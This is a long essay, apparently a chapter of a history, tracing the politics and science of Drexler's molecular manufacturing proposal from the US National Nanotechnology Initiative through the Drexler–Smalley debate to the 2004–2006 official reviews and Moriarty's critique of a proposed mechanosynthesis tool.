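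Clinton announced the NNI on 21 January 2000 at the California Institute of Technology, where Feynman had taught. The money grew quickly:

| Fiscal year | Federal funding for nanotechnology |
|---|---|
| 1997 | $115 million |
| 2000 | $270 million |
| 2001, requested | $495 million |
| 2001, approved | $422 million or $465 million |
| 2004 | almost $1 billion |

Lane gives a lower figure than McCray for the sum Congress approved for 2001, but by either figure, funding rose by more than half in a single year.

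The programme was spread over so many agencies that its planners needed a shared definition, and they chose one based on size, from 1 to 100 nanometres. Lane argued for that range on the grounds that materials and devices within it often have new and useful electrical, optical or mechanical properties. Size alone would have included most of chemistry, so the planners also asked for work that used these new properties or controlled matter at that scale. The definition did not exclude a machine that positions reactive molecules, but most of the researchers who qualified had no plans to build one, and their existing work on nanotubes, particles or electronics already fitted the definition.

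This breadth also won votes. Smalley told a House committee in June 1999 that nanotechnology was "intrinsically small science", meaning that the money would go to many individual researchers instead of one or two giant laboratories. About two-thirds of the money did go to universities. Senator Trent Lott backed the programme because some of the new facilities might come to states like his own Mississippi, which received little federal research money. The semiconductor industry lobbied for it, and almost everyone mentioned competition from Japan and Europe.

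The officials also wanted an exciting vision of the future, so they borrowed from Drexler. McCray traces a passage in Lane's 1998 testimony to Congress, about manufactured objects that could repair themselves, to Drexler's writings. The government's public brochure was titled *Nanotechnology: Shaping the World Atom by Atom*. Congress and the public therefore heard about rebuilding the world from its atoms, while the programme mostly funded research in chemistry, physics and materials.

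People at the time found the double meaning confusing. Smith's thesis, written before the NNI existed, puts worldwide investment in "molecular nanotechnology" at more than a billion dollars a year, but that figure covered all nanoscale research. Keiper (2003), in *The Nanotechnology Revolution*, complained that scientists used one word for two fields, one that might improve the world and one that might remake or destroy it. Drexler has since written, in *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, that the word "got hijacked" to fund research on nanomaterials. He has a point about the 1990s, because he had made the word famous, but he had also changed its meaning. The Japanese engineer Norio Taniguchi coined it in 1974 for high-precision machining.

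Sociologists call this kind of dispute boundary work, meaning an established field's efforts to define who and what belongs to it. McCray considers the scientists' attempts to separate their research from Drexler's visions a classic example. Kaplan and Radin (2011), in *Bounding an emerging technology*, treat the question of who may speak for nanotechnology as a political one, with consequences for funding and legislation. Established fields draw such boundaries against both good and bad ideas, so drawing one here is not evidence about whether a nanofactory could work. The scientists' lack of interest is also less informative about feasibility, because some of them had reasons unrelated to chemistry for keeping their distance.

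### Bill Joy's essay

In April 2000, while Congress was considering the first NNI budget, *Wired* published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" by Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy argued that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics were in one way more dangerous than nuclear weapons, because private companies would develop the new technologies and make them cheap and widely available, whereas building a nuclear weapon takes the resources of a state. His main worry about nanotechnology was Drexler's self-copying assemblers and the "grey goo" they might produce, and he called for a moratorium on further research.

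Joy's warning was awkward for the NNI's supporters. They had taken their more exciting promises from the same books that described the danger, and Joy was too successful a technologist for anyone to dismiss as an opponent of technology. A month later Christopher Bond, who chaired the Senate subcommittee that controlled the NSF's budget, mentioned the "hysteria and fear" around genetically modified food, and it was easy to imagine nanotechnology provoking the same reaction.

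Joy's essay probably had little effect on the budget. McCray found no direct evidence that it influenced the debate in Congress that summer. Bond's recorded doubts were about how the NSF would manage such a sudden increase, and a colleague wanted a long-term plan. Lane remembers very little opposition. But the essay created a problem for the programme's future reputation, which supporters could reduce by persuading people that assemblers were fantasy.

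Drexler and his allies believe this is what happened. The Foresight Institute has written that Smalley feared for government funding, so he tried to dismiss Joy's concerns by arguing in *Scientific American* in September 2001 that such machines were impossible. Drexler likewise accused the NNI's leaders of neglecting Feynman's vision because they worried that public alarm might interfere with research funding.

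The motive is plausible, since a machine that can't exist poses no danger. But it can't be the whole explanation, because Smalley had doubts before Joy's essay appeared. Smith reported in April 1998, two years before the essay, that Smalley and Merkle disagreed about when, or even whether, anyone would have a remotely controlled assembler. Joy may have given Smalley a reason to publish his doubts, but Smalley's motive doesn't affect whether his argument about chemistry is correct.

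### The study that Congress dropped

In 2003 Congress came close to ordering an official study of whether molecular manufacturing was feasible. In April Peterson, the president of Foresight, told the House Committee on Science about the technology's possible benefits, including production without pollution. In May the committee sent the full House the *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003*, a bill to give the nanotechnology programme a basis in law. The bill included a section headed "Study on molecular manufacturing".

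Under that section, the National Academy of Sciences would have had to start from the current state of the technology, identify the main scientific and technical barriers, and review any research that might help. It would then have tried to develop a consensus on whether molecular manufacturing was technically feasible. If so, it would also have estimated when commercial-scale production might be possible and recommended a research agenda. The bill never defined molecular manufacturing, and its opening sentence mentioned only making "materials and devices at the molecular scale", which describes much of ordinary chemistry. But anyone familiar with the subject would have known that the heading referred to Drexler's proposal.

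The House passed the bill on 7 May by 405 votes to 19, according to the legislative records of the US National Institutes of Health. The Senate passed the final version on 18 November, the House agreed two days later, and President George W. Bush signed it on 3 December. The U.S. Congress' *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003) ordered a one-time study of the technical feasibility of "molecular self-assembly" for manufacturing at the molecular scale. It no longer required the study to identify barriers, seek a consensus, estimate a date or draw up a research agenda.

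In self-assembly, molecules join up on their own, as the parts of a ribosome do, without a machine positioning them. Chemists already knew that this worked. An article in The New Atlantis that took Drexler's side argued that the new wording had made the study useless, because the study was now about whether people could do something they had already done.

According to the same article, the lobbyists were the NanoBusiness Alliance, which represented companies that sold or developed nanotechnology in the NNI's sense. Products on sale at the time included sunscreen and stain-resistant trousers. When Drexler's supporters blamed the Alliance for the change, its president, Mark Modzelewski, ridiculed them for inventing a "devious cabal". But another Alliance official had already admitted to a reporter that it had asked the staff of Senator John McCain, who chaired the Senate committee responsible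 for the bill, to have the study removed. The admission is good evidence that the Alliance asked for the change, but it doesn't show how much the request affected the outcome or who else wanted the study removed.

Modzelewski's own explanation, from a news report reproduced in Foresight Institute's *NanoBusiness Alliance spokesman attacks MNT*, was that neither the legitimate scientific community nor, in the end, Congress had any interest in "Drexler's futuristic sci-fi notions". But on 20 November, the day the House approved the bill without the original study, Representative Michael Burgess told the House that the country was moving "from an age of miniaturization to an age of self-replication". The Act also ordered a separate study of whether the country needed standards or guidelines for, among other things, self-replicating nanoscale machines, even though Congress had dropped the question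 of whether anyone could build machines of that general kind.

The Act authorised about $3.7 billion in spending by five agencies for the years 2005 to 2008. Many politicians talked about nanotechnology in Drexler's terms, but they also wanted to compete with Japan, help their universities and bring laboratories to their states, none of which required a nanofactory. The New Atlantis was therefore too simple in maintaining that politicians were really paying for Drexler's vision because nobody would spend billions on better trousers.

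The lost study might have mattered less than either side believed. The New Atlantis expected it to settle the question "once and for all", but a committee in 2004 would have had the same calculations as everyone else and almost no experiments to compare them with. The National Research Council panel that carried out the replacement study examined Drexler's calculations anyway. The more serious loss was probably the research agenda, because a list of first experiments backed by the National Academy could have given chemists specific work to seek funding for.

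### Why the proposal stayed outside

Luke Muehlhauser investigated this question for Open Philanthropy's *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017), which looks at how philanthropists have helped young fields to grow. He paired molecular manufacturing with cryonics, since both had attracted steady advocacy for decades and very little scientific work. He found three features in both that might have stunted their growth:

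- Their advocates addressed a broad public before they had done much technical work. Scientists in neighbouring fields resented the attention, and some wrongly assumed that money had come with it.
- The advocates were dismissive of those neighbouring fields, although they needed their skills and their funding agencies.
- The neighbouring scientists responded with boundary work to keep the newcomers out.

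All three fit the events described above. Drexler's 1998 speech is a fair example of the second. The third has less support in Muehlhauser's text than it seems to, because his detailed examples come from cryonics. Biologists who study freezing kept cryonicists out of their societies and, by one cryonicist's account, threatened to boycott the company that supplied cryonicists' storage vessels. On molecular manufacturing, he mainly mentions that the NNI left Drexler out. He dates the NNI to 2003 and credits it to Bush, but Clinton launched it in 2000.

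Muehlhauser wrote that he was very uncertain whether any of these features had made much difference, and that doubts about feasibility might entirely explain the slow growth.

Several facts support that simpler explanation. Fourteen years passed between *Engines of Creation* and the NNI, so exclusion from the NNI cannot account for the lack of progress in that time. Lobbying in Washington also does not easily explain why no other government set up a programme to build Drexler's machines. Japan's trade ministry pledged about $225 million to nanotechnology in 1991, and directed it towards the electronics industry. Chemists had a professional reason to work on other problems, because *Nanosystems* contained little about the first steps and even a sympathetic reader would have struggled to find an experiment to start.

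But it is hard to separate whether the proposal was unconvincing from whether it was excluded, because each can cause the other. A proposal without experimental support attracts few researchers and little money, so nobody runs the experiments that might support it. After about 2000, young chemists also had to consider how working on the proposal would affect their careers. They could get NNI money for work on nanotubes and had little to gain from being associated with grey goo.

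Drexler says that scientists rejected something he had not proposed. In *When Ideas Round to False*, he describes how a complicated idea loses its conditions as it spreads, until people repeat a simpler, false version. His proposal was to guide chemical reactions by limiting how molecules can move. Journalists turned this into building "atom by atom", and then into tiny robots with fingers that pick up single atoms and stack them like toy bricks. Drexler agrees that such robots are chemically absurd, since an atom that bonds strongly cannot simply be picked up and put down, so chemists were right to reject them. In his view, their refutation was then oversimplified too, and people came to believe that no nanoscale machine could build anything with atomic precision, although cells do it constantly.

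Independent evidence supports part of this. In 1999, MIT Technology Review described both of Drexler's books as being about self-replicating robots that would make materials one atom at a time, but the factory in *Nanosystems* is fixed in place. Even Muehlhauser, a careful and fairly sympathetic reader, described the technology in 2017 as very small, mobile assemblers.

Drexler's account leaves out how much of the simple version came from him and his allies. *Engines of Creation* described assemblers that copied themselves. Merkle, a director of Foresight, still told MIT Technology Review in 1999 that self-replicating assemblers with robotic arms were the most likely route. In the 2001 magazine article that he now cites as his correction, Drexler asked readers to picture a robotic arm taking loaded tools from a conveyor belt. This image is consistent with what he says he meant, because the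 arm applies tools and has no fingers for gripping bare atoms, but readers could very easily remember it as the simple version.

The account best fits critics who knew the idea only from magazines. It fits Richard Jones less well, because he had read *Nanosystems* and doubted the hard, dry machinery that the book actually proposes.

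## 2001 to 2003: the exchange between Drexler and Smalley

Richard Smalley was the most prominent scientist to argue that Drexler's assemblers could not work. He made his case in *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, a two-page article in *Scientific American* in September 2001, and defended it in *Chemical & Engineering News* in December 2003. According to the 2001 article's subtitle, Drexler's nanometre-scale robots would never arrive. By his last letter, Smalley was arguing that only a few reactions would work reliably in such a machine, a much weaker claim that Drexler found harder to answer.

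### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Smalley argued that the electrons holding an atom in place respond to every other atom nearby, so a robot arm that inserts one atom disturbs its neighbours (quoted in a mailing-list post, *Re: SciAm: nano and cryonics*, Finney, 2001). He concluded that the robot would need an extra arm to control each neighbour. But the reaction happens in a region about a nanometre across, and the arms are made of atoms too, so they can't all fit. He called this the "fat fingers" problem. His "sticky fingers" problem was that the atoms at the end of an arm would bond to the atom they were carrying, so the arm would often be unable to release it in the right place.

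Smalley called both problems fundamental and wrote that self-replicating mechanical nanobots "are simply not possible in our world". He was denying level 1 of the five-level scale, the claim that physical law permits the machine, so his argument had to cover every possible design.

Smalley was right that a dozen arms would not fit into a cubic nanometre, but he wrongly assumed that a reaction needs an arm for every atom. Nothing holds the atoms in a chemist's flask, yet many reactions give mostly the intended product, because atoms move towards arrangements of lower energy and their existing bonds limit where they can go. For example, the 60 carbon atoms of buckminsterfullerene, the molecule whose discovery won Smalley a share of the Nobel Prize, form a cage without anything guiding them.

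The assumption is reasonable for a machine that could force any atoms into any arrangement, however unstable, because such a machine might well need to control all of them. *Re: Smalley's Objection to MNT feasibility*, a mailing-list post, quotes an earlier version of the argument in which Smalley said that a robot would need this much control to be "completely universal". The fat-fingers argument therefore works against a machine that can build anything, but Drexler had said in 1986 that assemblers could not do that, and the argument fails against a machine that uses only reactions in which the neighbouring atoms already move the right way.

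An experimenter could test the argument by bringing one molecule to a chosen partner with a single tip and checking whether they bond. Ho and Lee had done this in 1999, two years before Smalley's article. They used an STM to pick up a carbon monoxide molecule from a very cold silver surface and bond it to a single iron atom. Freitas and Merkle cite the experiment as evidence that one "finger" can be enough.

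Smalley's sticky-fingers argument gives good reason to expect many combinations of materials to fail, but it doesn't show that all of them will. A tool can let go of its load if the load bonds more strongly to the workpiece than to the tool, and that depends on the materials. As Freitas and Merkle reply, the existence of some unworkable reactions doesn't rule out workable ones. They also point to the ribosome, which releases each finished protein without difficulty.

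Stickiness is a more serious objection at level 3, reliability, because a tool that failed to release its load once in twenty attempts would ruin any long construction. Experimenters can measure stickiness by withdrawing the tool many times and counting how often the load stays behind, as the Canadian researchers did in 2026.

### Nineteen million years

Smalley's article also contains a calculation that looks like a third objection. The philosopher Bueno quotes it in full in *The Drexler-Smalley Debate on Nanotechnology* (2004). A mole of a substance contains about 6 × 10²³ atoms, which Smalley took to weigh about 30 grams. An assembler placing a billion atoms a second would need 6 × 10¹⁴ seconds, or about 19 million years, to make that much.

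The arithmetic is correct. Smalley used it to argue that assemblers would have to copy themselves to be useful, which is a point about level 4 (useful scale and cost). He did not offer it as proof that assemblers were impossible. He then supposed that each robot contained a billion atoms and could therefore copy itself in one second. After 60 seconds of doubling there would be about 10¹⁸ robots, which together would make the 30 grams in 0.6 milliseconds.

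Half of his conclusion follows. Machines must at some stage make more machines, because getting from one arm to the 10¹⁶ or so needed to make a kilogram in an hour takes about 53 doublings. But they could be fixed arms that build more fixed arms, with power and instructions from outside, rather than free-roaming robots that carry their own instructions. The relevant experiment would be to have one positioning device build working parts for another and to measure how long it takes.

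Smalley had raised a better objection about scale in November 1997, when Pescovitz interviewed him for the *Los Angeles Times* article *Scientists Pursue an Atomic Bricklayer*. He said the promise of abundance assumed that a complete assembler would fit into a cubic micrometre. If it took up a cubic centimetre instead, billions of them would not fit into a coffee cup, and making anything would take years. Nobody had a complete design, so the assembler's size was unknown.

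### The charge of a straw man

Before the end of 2001, Drexler and seven colleagues, including Freitas, Merkle and Peterson, wrote a reply called *A Debate About Assemblers*. According to Foresight Institute's *IMM responds to critics in Scientific American*, the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, where Drexler was a research fellow, posted it with an answer to George Whitesides, who had criticised assemblers in the same issue of the magazine.

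Freitas and Merkle argue against Smalley at length in their 2004 book. Many reactions involve only two reactants, they say, so one can sit on a surface while a single tool brings the other. If that proved too crowded, chemists could make parts of 10 to 100 atoms in bulk by ordinary methods, and the machine's arm would only have to join them. A designer needs to count the objects that a machine must hold, rather than the atoms that move during a reaction, which is what Smalley counted.

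In April 2003 Drexler sent Smalley an open letter accusing him of attacking a straw man. Drexler wrote that he had always proposed positioning reactive molecules, never manipulating individual atoms. He said that assemblers, like enzymes and ribosomes, neither had nor needed "Smalley fingers".

Drexler's technical publications largely support this charge. His typical design has one tool with a reactive tip. The closest thing to Smalley's picture is some work by Merkle on reactions in which two, three or four tools meet at one place, which is still far short of one tool for every atom. But correcting Smalley's picture of the machine does not show that Drexler's machine would work, and the letter did not describe a single reaction.

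Smalley promised an answer within weeks. When none had come by 2 July, Drexler wrote again in *Toward closure* (2003) and compared three of Smalley's statements. In 1999 Smalley had told the Senate that people would learn to build "one atom at a time". In 2001 he wrote that putting every atom in its place would take "magic fingers". In March 2003 he told presidential advisers that the ultimate nanotechnology builds one atom at a time. Drexler suggested that Smalley had abandoned his 2001 position.

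The three statements are compatible, though. Smalley could believe that chemists would learn to make large structures with every atom in its place, such as a perfect nanotube, without believing that a robot arm could put the atoms there. Drexler drew much the same distinction in his letter between controlling where atoms end up and gripping each one to move it there.

### Enzymes and water

*Chemical & Engineering News* reprinted the open letter on 1 December 2003 with three new ones. In *Nanotechnology*, Baum (2003) introduced them by asking whether molecular assemblers were "physically possible".

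Smalley began his reply by apologising for any offence and wrote that reading *Engines of Creation* in 1991 had started his own work in nanotechnology. He then extended the fingers argument from atoms to molecules, arguing that a molecule would need even more fingers because it has more atoms to control. This version is weaker than the original because the atoms in a molecule hold each other in place, as Drexler pointed out in the next letter.

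The rest of Smalley's letter depends on a misreading. Drexler had written that assemblers, like enzymes, have no fingers. Smalley took him to mean that assemblers would use something like enzymes, and agreed that such a machine could do precise chemistry. Bueno reads Drexler's sentence the same way.

Smalley had discussed this idea in the 1997 interview, four years before he wrote "never". He said that a robot's finger would need a catalyst or an enzyme at its tip to build with atoms, "and then I think you can do it".

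Smalley now asked what would follow if the tips were enzymes, which led to what Bueno calls "Smalley's dilemma". Enzymes work only in water, he wrote, so a machine based on them could not make anything that water destroys. He doubted that it could make crystals of silicon, steel, copper, aluminium or titanium. If the machine worked without water, it would depend on "a vast area of chemistry that has eluded us for centuries".

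The first half of the dilemma concerns what an assembler could make, and even if it is correct, a water-based assembler could still be possible and useful. Smalley's premise that enzymes work only in water is also wrong. Foresight Institute's *Is the Revolution Real?* cites a 1984 *Science* paper by Zaks and Klibanov, which showed that many enzymes also function in organic solvents containing almost no water. A few even act on vapours. But enzymes in solvents still do their usual chemistry, and none of these examples builds diamond, so they don't supply the chemistry that Drexler needed.

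The second half is stronger, although Smalley overstated it, because dry chemistry was already in use. Manufacturers grew silicon and diamond films from gases on hot, dry surfaces, and Smalley's own field, carbon nanotubes, relied on similar methods. But these processes add atoms wherever the surface will accept them. No dry process could reliably add a chosen chemical group at one chosen site and then go on to the next. Smalley was entitled to ask for an example, and the test would have been to use a positioned tool to make one strong bond in a vacuum, at a site chosen in advance.

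### Factories and positional control

Drexler replied that his proposed nanofactory contained no enzymes, living cells or roaming, self-copying robots. Smalley had also asked about damaged tools and error correction, which Drexler treated as systems engineering problems to be handled with spare components and tolerance for failures.

Drexler's chemical argument took up only a few paragraphs. In solution, molecules collide at random, so a chemist must find reactants that react at the right site and no others. A machine can keep a molecule away from the wrong sites and hold two reactants in the best orientation while they collide more than a trillion times a second. For suitably chosen reactants, he wrote, a machine could carry out millions of steps a second as reliably as a computer switches bits.

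As a rough estimate, at a million operations a second the two reactants have at most a microsecond together, long enough for about a million collisions. Each collision's chance of getting over an energy barrier of height *E* is roughly e^(−*E*/*kT*), where *kT* is the unit of heat energy used earlier to calculate positioning errors. For the reaction to fail no more than once in a trillion operations, its barrier must be no higher than about 10 *kT*, which is less than a tenth of the strength of a carbon–carbon bond. Positioning does help, because it provides a very large number of well-aimed attempts.

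Unwanted reactions between the same two molecules get just as many attempts as the intended one. For an unwanted reaction to be a trillion times rarer, its barrier must be about 28 *kT* higher. An arm can keep away molecules that should not meet, but it has no such control over how two molecules react once it brings them together. Pushing harder may lower both barriers. Drexler's argument therefore holds for reactions between molecules that should not meet, which are a large class of errors, but for the rest it depends on the words "suitably chosen".

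A reader's comment on *Did Smalley deliver a killer blow to Drexlerian MNT?*, a discussion on Jones's blog, gives a reason for optimism. A floppy molecule can go wrong just by changing shape, whereas a stiff surface usually has to break and remake bonds, which takes more energy. Many unwanted reactions should therefore have higher barriers, but someone would have to calculate or measure the barrier in each case.

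The magazine printed one specific reaction as an illustration to the exchange. A tool holds a reactive carbon atom by a double bond and pushes it into a bond on the workpiece, with no energy barrier. The tool then twists through 90 degrees, which breaks half of the double bond, and pulls away to break the other half, leaving the carbon atom on the workpiece. In 1998, Walch and Merkle had published quantum-chemical calculations for a version of this reaction on a diamond surface.

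This was the best answer in the exchange to both the sticky-fingers problem and Smalley's request for a dry chemistry, because the twist and the pull make the tool let go. Bueno is therefore too harsh when he writes that Drexler addressed neither half of the dilemma. But the answer was a calculation about one reaction, and Drexler put it in a picture caption, though he could have built his letter around it. In the text he claimed levels 3 and 4, with computer-like reliability and enormous productivity. A laboratory could have begun testing the reliability claim by running that reaction a few hundred times.

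### "A very, very short list"

Smalley's last letter opened angrily. He wrote that Drexler had "walked out of the room" where they were going to talk about real chemistry and gone back to his mechanical world. He repeated a comparison from the 1997 interview, that nobody can make a boy and a girl fall in love by pushing them together. He argued that reacting atoms have to follow a particular path through a space with three dimensions for each atom, and that a mechanical arm controls only a few of those dimensions.

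Reactions in a flask take place in the same many-dimensional space and often give the right product, so the number of dimensions doesn't settle the question. The answer depends on whether the intended path is much easier than the others.

Smalley agreed that pushing two molecules together would make them react, but said the reaction would usually not be the one anyone wanted. Drexler had written that if one set of conditions gave the wrong product, a designer could choose other conditions or another target. Smalley replied that he had never seen a convincing argument that the list of conditions and targets that worked reliably could be "anything but a very, very short list".

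This was Smalley's best argument, and to make it he had dropped his objection about fingers without saying so. If some reactions work reliably, physical law permits mechanosynthesis and the dispute moves to levels 3 and 4. How many reactions work also depends on how reliable each one has to be. An unwanted reaction is a thousand times rarer than the intended one if its barrier is about 7 *kT* higher, and a trillion times rarer if its barrier is about 28 *kT* higher. Many more reactions would meet the first standard than the second, so Smalley's argument could hold for a factory with Drexler's error rates but fail for a slower machine that checks for errors.

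A short list of reactions might also be enough. Ribosomes make proteins by repeating one kind of reaction, usually with just 20 building blocks. A machine that made only diamond might need a few reactions for adding carbon, a few for adding and removing hydrogen, and some way to recharge its tools. The list would have to cover every step in making a useful product, including its edges and corners, because one missing step can stop the whole construction. In 2003 neither man could say whether a short list would do that. Researchers could have made progress by listing the steps needed for one small diamond part, calculating the energy barrier for each, and then trying them in order with a real tool.

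Smalley wrote that the tool at the end of the arm would have to be very similar to an enzyme, and that any such system would need a liquid. The second claim does not follow from the first. An enzyme gets its precision from a group of atoms arranged around the reaction site, and Drexler had already proposed attaching such groups to his tools. The two men disagreed about whether these groups would work well enough when dry.

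Smalley closed by describing 30 essays he had read by Houston school students. Nearly half the students assumed that self-replicating nanobots were possible, and most were deeply worried. "You and people around you have scared our children," he wrote. Foresight Institute's *Richard Smalley derides concept of nanobots* reproduces his text for a 2000 US government report, in which he made a similar appeal, calling nanobots "an impossible, childish fantasy" that should not scare people away from nanotechnology. In the exchange, Smalley was still arguing against a free-roaming robot after Drexler had told him that the factory contained none.

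### Who had to prove it

Smalley ended his technical argument by inferring that, because Drexler had failed to provide a working strategy, Drexler must "implicitly concur" that the idea could not work.

That does not follow, because the lack of a strategy is good evidence that nobody was about to build an assembler but very little evidence about what physical law permits. Feynman had no working strategy for correcting electron lenses in 1959, yet he did not concede that correction was impossible. Smalley had also shifted the burden of proof. His earlier "never" required an argument that covered every design, but he was now asking Drexler to produce a design that worked.

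Drexler treated silence in much the same way. In April 2003 he wrote that Smalley's use of a straw man might lead people to suspect that nobody had found a valid criticism, and in July he took Smalley's failure to reply as a sign of retreat. In his December letter he wrote that the analysis in *Nanosystems* had withstood ten years of scientific scrutiny. That is impressive only if many qualified people had looked for errors, and most chemists had ignored the book. The Foresight Institute went further and called the idea that there was scientific evidence against the technology "a chemists' urban legend".

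Freitas and Merkle were more careful, and held Smalley to the usual standard for an impossibility argument, which is that it must rule out every possible design. Their model was the proof that no computer program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop (the halting problem). Smalley's argument did not meet that standard. Freitas and Merkle needed only one feasible design to prove their own case, but they did not have a complete one.

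They were less careful about dates. They noted that the first automatic self-copying toy, in 2002, came 45 years after the first hand-operated one, in 1957. They then added 45 years to the early 1970s, when researchers had reassembled a living amoeba from separate parts, and predicted the first molecular assembler or nanofactory for 2015 to 2019. Nobody built one in those years. The failed forecast has no bearing on level 1, but it shows how easily the claim that nobody had proved the technology impossible became a prediction that it was coming soon.

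Drexler argued that his machines were possible, but he also called for a coordinated national engineering effort to develop them, warning that failing to do so would amount to "unilateral disarmament". Smalley could fairly demand a plan before the country paid for that effort. Both letters in which Drexler argued his case also asked for an independent scientific review, which would have cost very little, and Smalley never responded to that request.

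### Why the two men talked past each other

Bueno attributes the deadlock to incommensurability, a term from the philosophy of science for rival views that lack shared standards for judging them. He finds three kinds in the exchange. Drexler relied on mechanical theories and Smalley on chemical ones. They had different concepts of an assembler. They also disagreed about method, since Drexler thought theoretical analysis could establish that something was possible, while Smalley wanted laboratory results.

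The third difference is real, but Bueno exaggerates the first. Drexler appealed to transition-state theory, the standard chemical theory of reaction rates, and Bueno concedes in a note that his contrast between mechanical and chemical theories is "a bit rough". Drexler and Smalley could have agreed on what a reaction barrier is and how to calculate one. In *Two Cultures of Nanotechnology?*, Bensaude-Vincent (2004) notes that Drexler and his opponents also agreed in describing living systems as machines, although they had very different ideas of what such a machine is.

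Bueno proposes judging the two approaches by their relation to instruments, since both sides accepted that nobody could build an assembler without suitable microscopes. On that basis he finds Smalley's demand for detectable results more adequate, though he adds that this does not make Smalley's criticism of Drexler correct. He moves too quickly from instruments to detectable results, because people may need an instrument to build something but not to work out whether physics allows it. But he was right to look to instruments for an answer, because a scanning tunneling microscope that could place a reactive group and then image the result would have produced evidence that Drexler and Smalley both had reason to accept.

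Kaplan and Radin look instead at where the debate appeared. They call magazines such as *Chemical & Engineering News* "para-scientific" media, meaning publications that have close ties to scientific journals but also try to reach other readers. In their account, Drexler and Smalley used the magazine to define the boundaries of the field, while the magazine's staff used the two men to reduce a complicated set of uncertainties to two opposed positions.

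The printed feature supports them. Its headline presented the case "for and against" assemblers, and it opened with a yes-or-no question, although the useful questions were which reactions would work and how often. The original open letter had 16 references, but the printed version kept only a few and dropped the one to the eight-author reply of 2001, so readers could not tell from it that a detailed answer to the fingers argument already existed. But the magazine did not create the opposition, since Smalley had already used the word "never" two years earlier.

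The same magazine published readers' responses by Appelman, Phoenix and colleagues in January, under the title *Drexler and Smalley* (2004). As a news magazine, it had no referees to review the two men's arguments. A journal's referees could have asked Smalley what was wrong with the carbon-placing reaction and asked Drexler for a list of other reactions with their calculated energy barriers.

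## 2004 to 2024: official reviews, better-informed critics and few experiments

In 2003 Drexler asked for an independent scientific review of molecular manufacturing. Within three years two official bodies, one in Britain and one in the United States, had reviewed it, but the dispute continued much as before. The reviewers wrote about six pages on the question in total and had hardly any experiments to judge. Better criticism came from two British physicists, Philip Moriarty and Richard Jones, and Moriarty eventually won a grant to try the first steps in his laboratory.

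### Six pages

The Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering published a report on nanotechnology in 2004. Open Philanthropy later found that only pages 28 and 109 discussed anything resembling Drexler's proposal. Those pages cited his exchange with Smalley, a paper he had written with Phoenix, and the opinion of George Whitesides, the Harvard chemist who had criticised assemblers in 2001. They did not cite *Nanosystems*.

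The reviewers described a machine that could make any object by selecting atoms from its surroundings. They had seen no evidence in refereed journals that such a machine was possible, and no interest in developing it among mainstream scientists or companies. Their verdict is fair for a machine that can make anything, but Drexler was no longer proposing one. His paper with Phoenix stressed the advantages of desktop nanofactories over microscopic self-copying machines, according to Foresight Institute's *Feasibility of Molecular Manufacturing*. In *Engines of Distortion*, Drexler (2005) complained that the report had twice misstated his views while citing publications in which he said the opposite. The reviewers' claim about refereed journals was also too strong if calculations count as evidence, because Walch and Merkle had published theirs in the journal *Nanotechnology* six years earlier.

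The American review was more careful. Congress had dropped its planned study of molecular manufacturing and ordered one of molecular self-assembly instead. A committee of the National Research Council, part of the National Academies, carried it out. The committee held a workshop in February 2005, and Phoenix wrote a paper for it at the committee's request (the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology published a later version). The committee then chose to address the broader question of molecular manufacturing as well.

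In considering errors, the committee returned to roughly the question that Congress had removed. It wrote in the National Research Council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006) that self-assembly can make materials and simple devices but cannot correct mistakes, so the chance of a fault grows with the number of parts. Making complicated products therefore requires machinery that restricts how the parts can move or throws out the bad ones. The committee noted that people don't usually call such processes self-assembly.

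The National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006) devotes four of its 200 pages to that question. The chapter's notes cite Drexler's 1981 paper, his book *Engines of Creation* and, several times, *Nanosystems*, but nothing by Smalley.

The committee found no specific flaw in Drexler's calculations, which it said used accepted scientific knowledge. It also reported that many scientists foresaw a distant future in which people could build nearly any stable chemical structure from the bottom up. But it would not endorse the performance figures, saying that the range of reactions, error rates, speed and energy efficiency that such systems could eventually reach "cannot be reliably predicted at this time". Those four quantities determine whether a nanofactory would be reliable and economical (levels 3 and 4 of the five-level scale), and the committee thought only experiments could supply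 them. It noted that a computer model can show that a structure would be stable, but not how to build it.

The committee recommended funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations linked to the theory, and asked for a short list of basic experimental steps and some proof-of-principle studies. Drexler was pleased. His summary, which The New Atlantis reproduces, credits the committee with finding that his analysis "addresses the major technical questions". The committee had written only that somebody had provided technical arguments on the main points, which describes the literature more than it judges it. Still, Drexler was right that the committee wanted research in this direction to be supported.

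Keiper reported in The New Atlantis, soon after the fiftieth anniversary of Feynman's talk, that no federal research money had gone even to the exploratory experiments the committee had called for. This may have been a slight overstatement, because the Pentagon's research agency was by then paying the Texas company Zyvex to pattern silicon with microscope tips. But nobody in government had set up a programme to test Drexler's chemistry.

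### Moriarty and the first tool

Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, had spent about a decade moving single molecules on surfaces with scanning probe microscopes. These include the STM and the atomic force microscope (AFM), which senses the force between its tip and the surface. In December 2004 he sent an eight-page critique to Phoenix, who ran research at the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a group concerned with the consequences of molecular manufacturing. Jones published the critique on his blog, Soft Machines, in *Is mechanosynthesis feasible?*, and the correspondence that followed ran to 56 pages.

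Its main target was Freitas's proposal for making the first mechanosynthesis tool. The working part was a small cage-shaped molecule holding a pair of carbon atoms at one end. A microscope can't grip something that small, so Freitas suggested fixing the molecule to a surface with its working end down and growing diamond on its back from a hot gas. The diamond was supposed to widen as it grew, forming an upside-down pyramid that would serve as a handle.

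Moriarty replied that other researchers had grown diamond crystals from seed molecules but had never grown inverted pyramids. Jones thought the crystal would very probably not take the required shape. Phoenix pointed out that Freitas had a second method, pressing a broken microscope tip onto the molecule so that the two bond. Freitas himself had written that this would give "an inferior tool". He said the molecule's position and angle would be poorly controlled, which is a serious defect in a technique meant to control position.

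The tool also often failed to release its pair of carbon atoms. In Freitas and Merkle's own simulations, it left the pair on the diamond surface in only one attempt out of five. By their calculation, pulling the pair back off the surface took less energy than leaving it there. A version that used silicon atoms in place of germanium failed every time. This is Smalley's sticky-fingers problem in a specific molecule, with numbers that other people could check. It was a fault in one design, and in a later, more detailed simulation the germanium tool succeeded every time. The disagreement between the two simulations was a good reason to do the experiment.

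### Which surfaces will hold still

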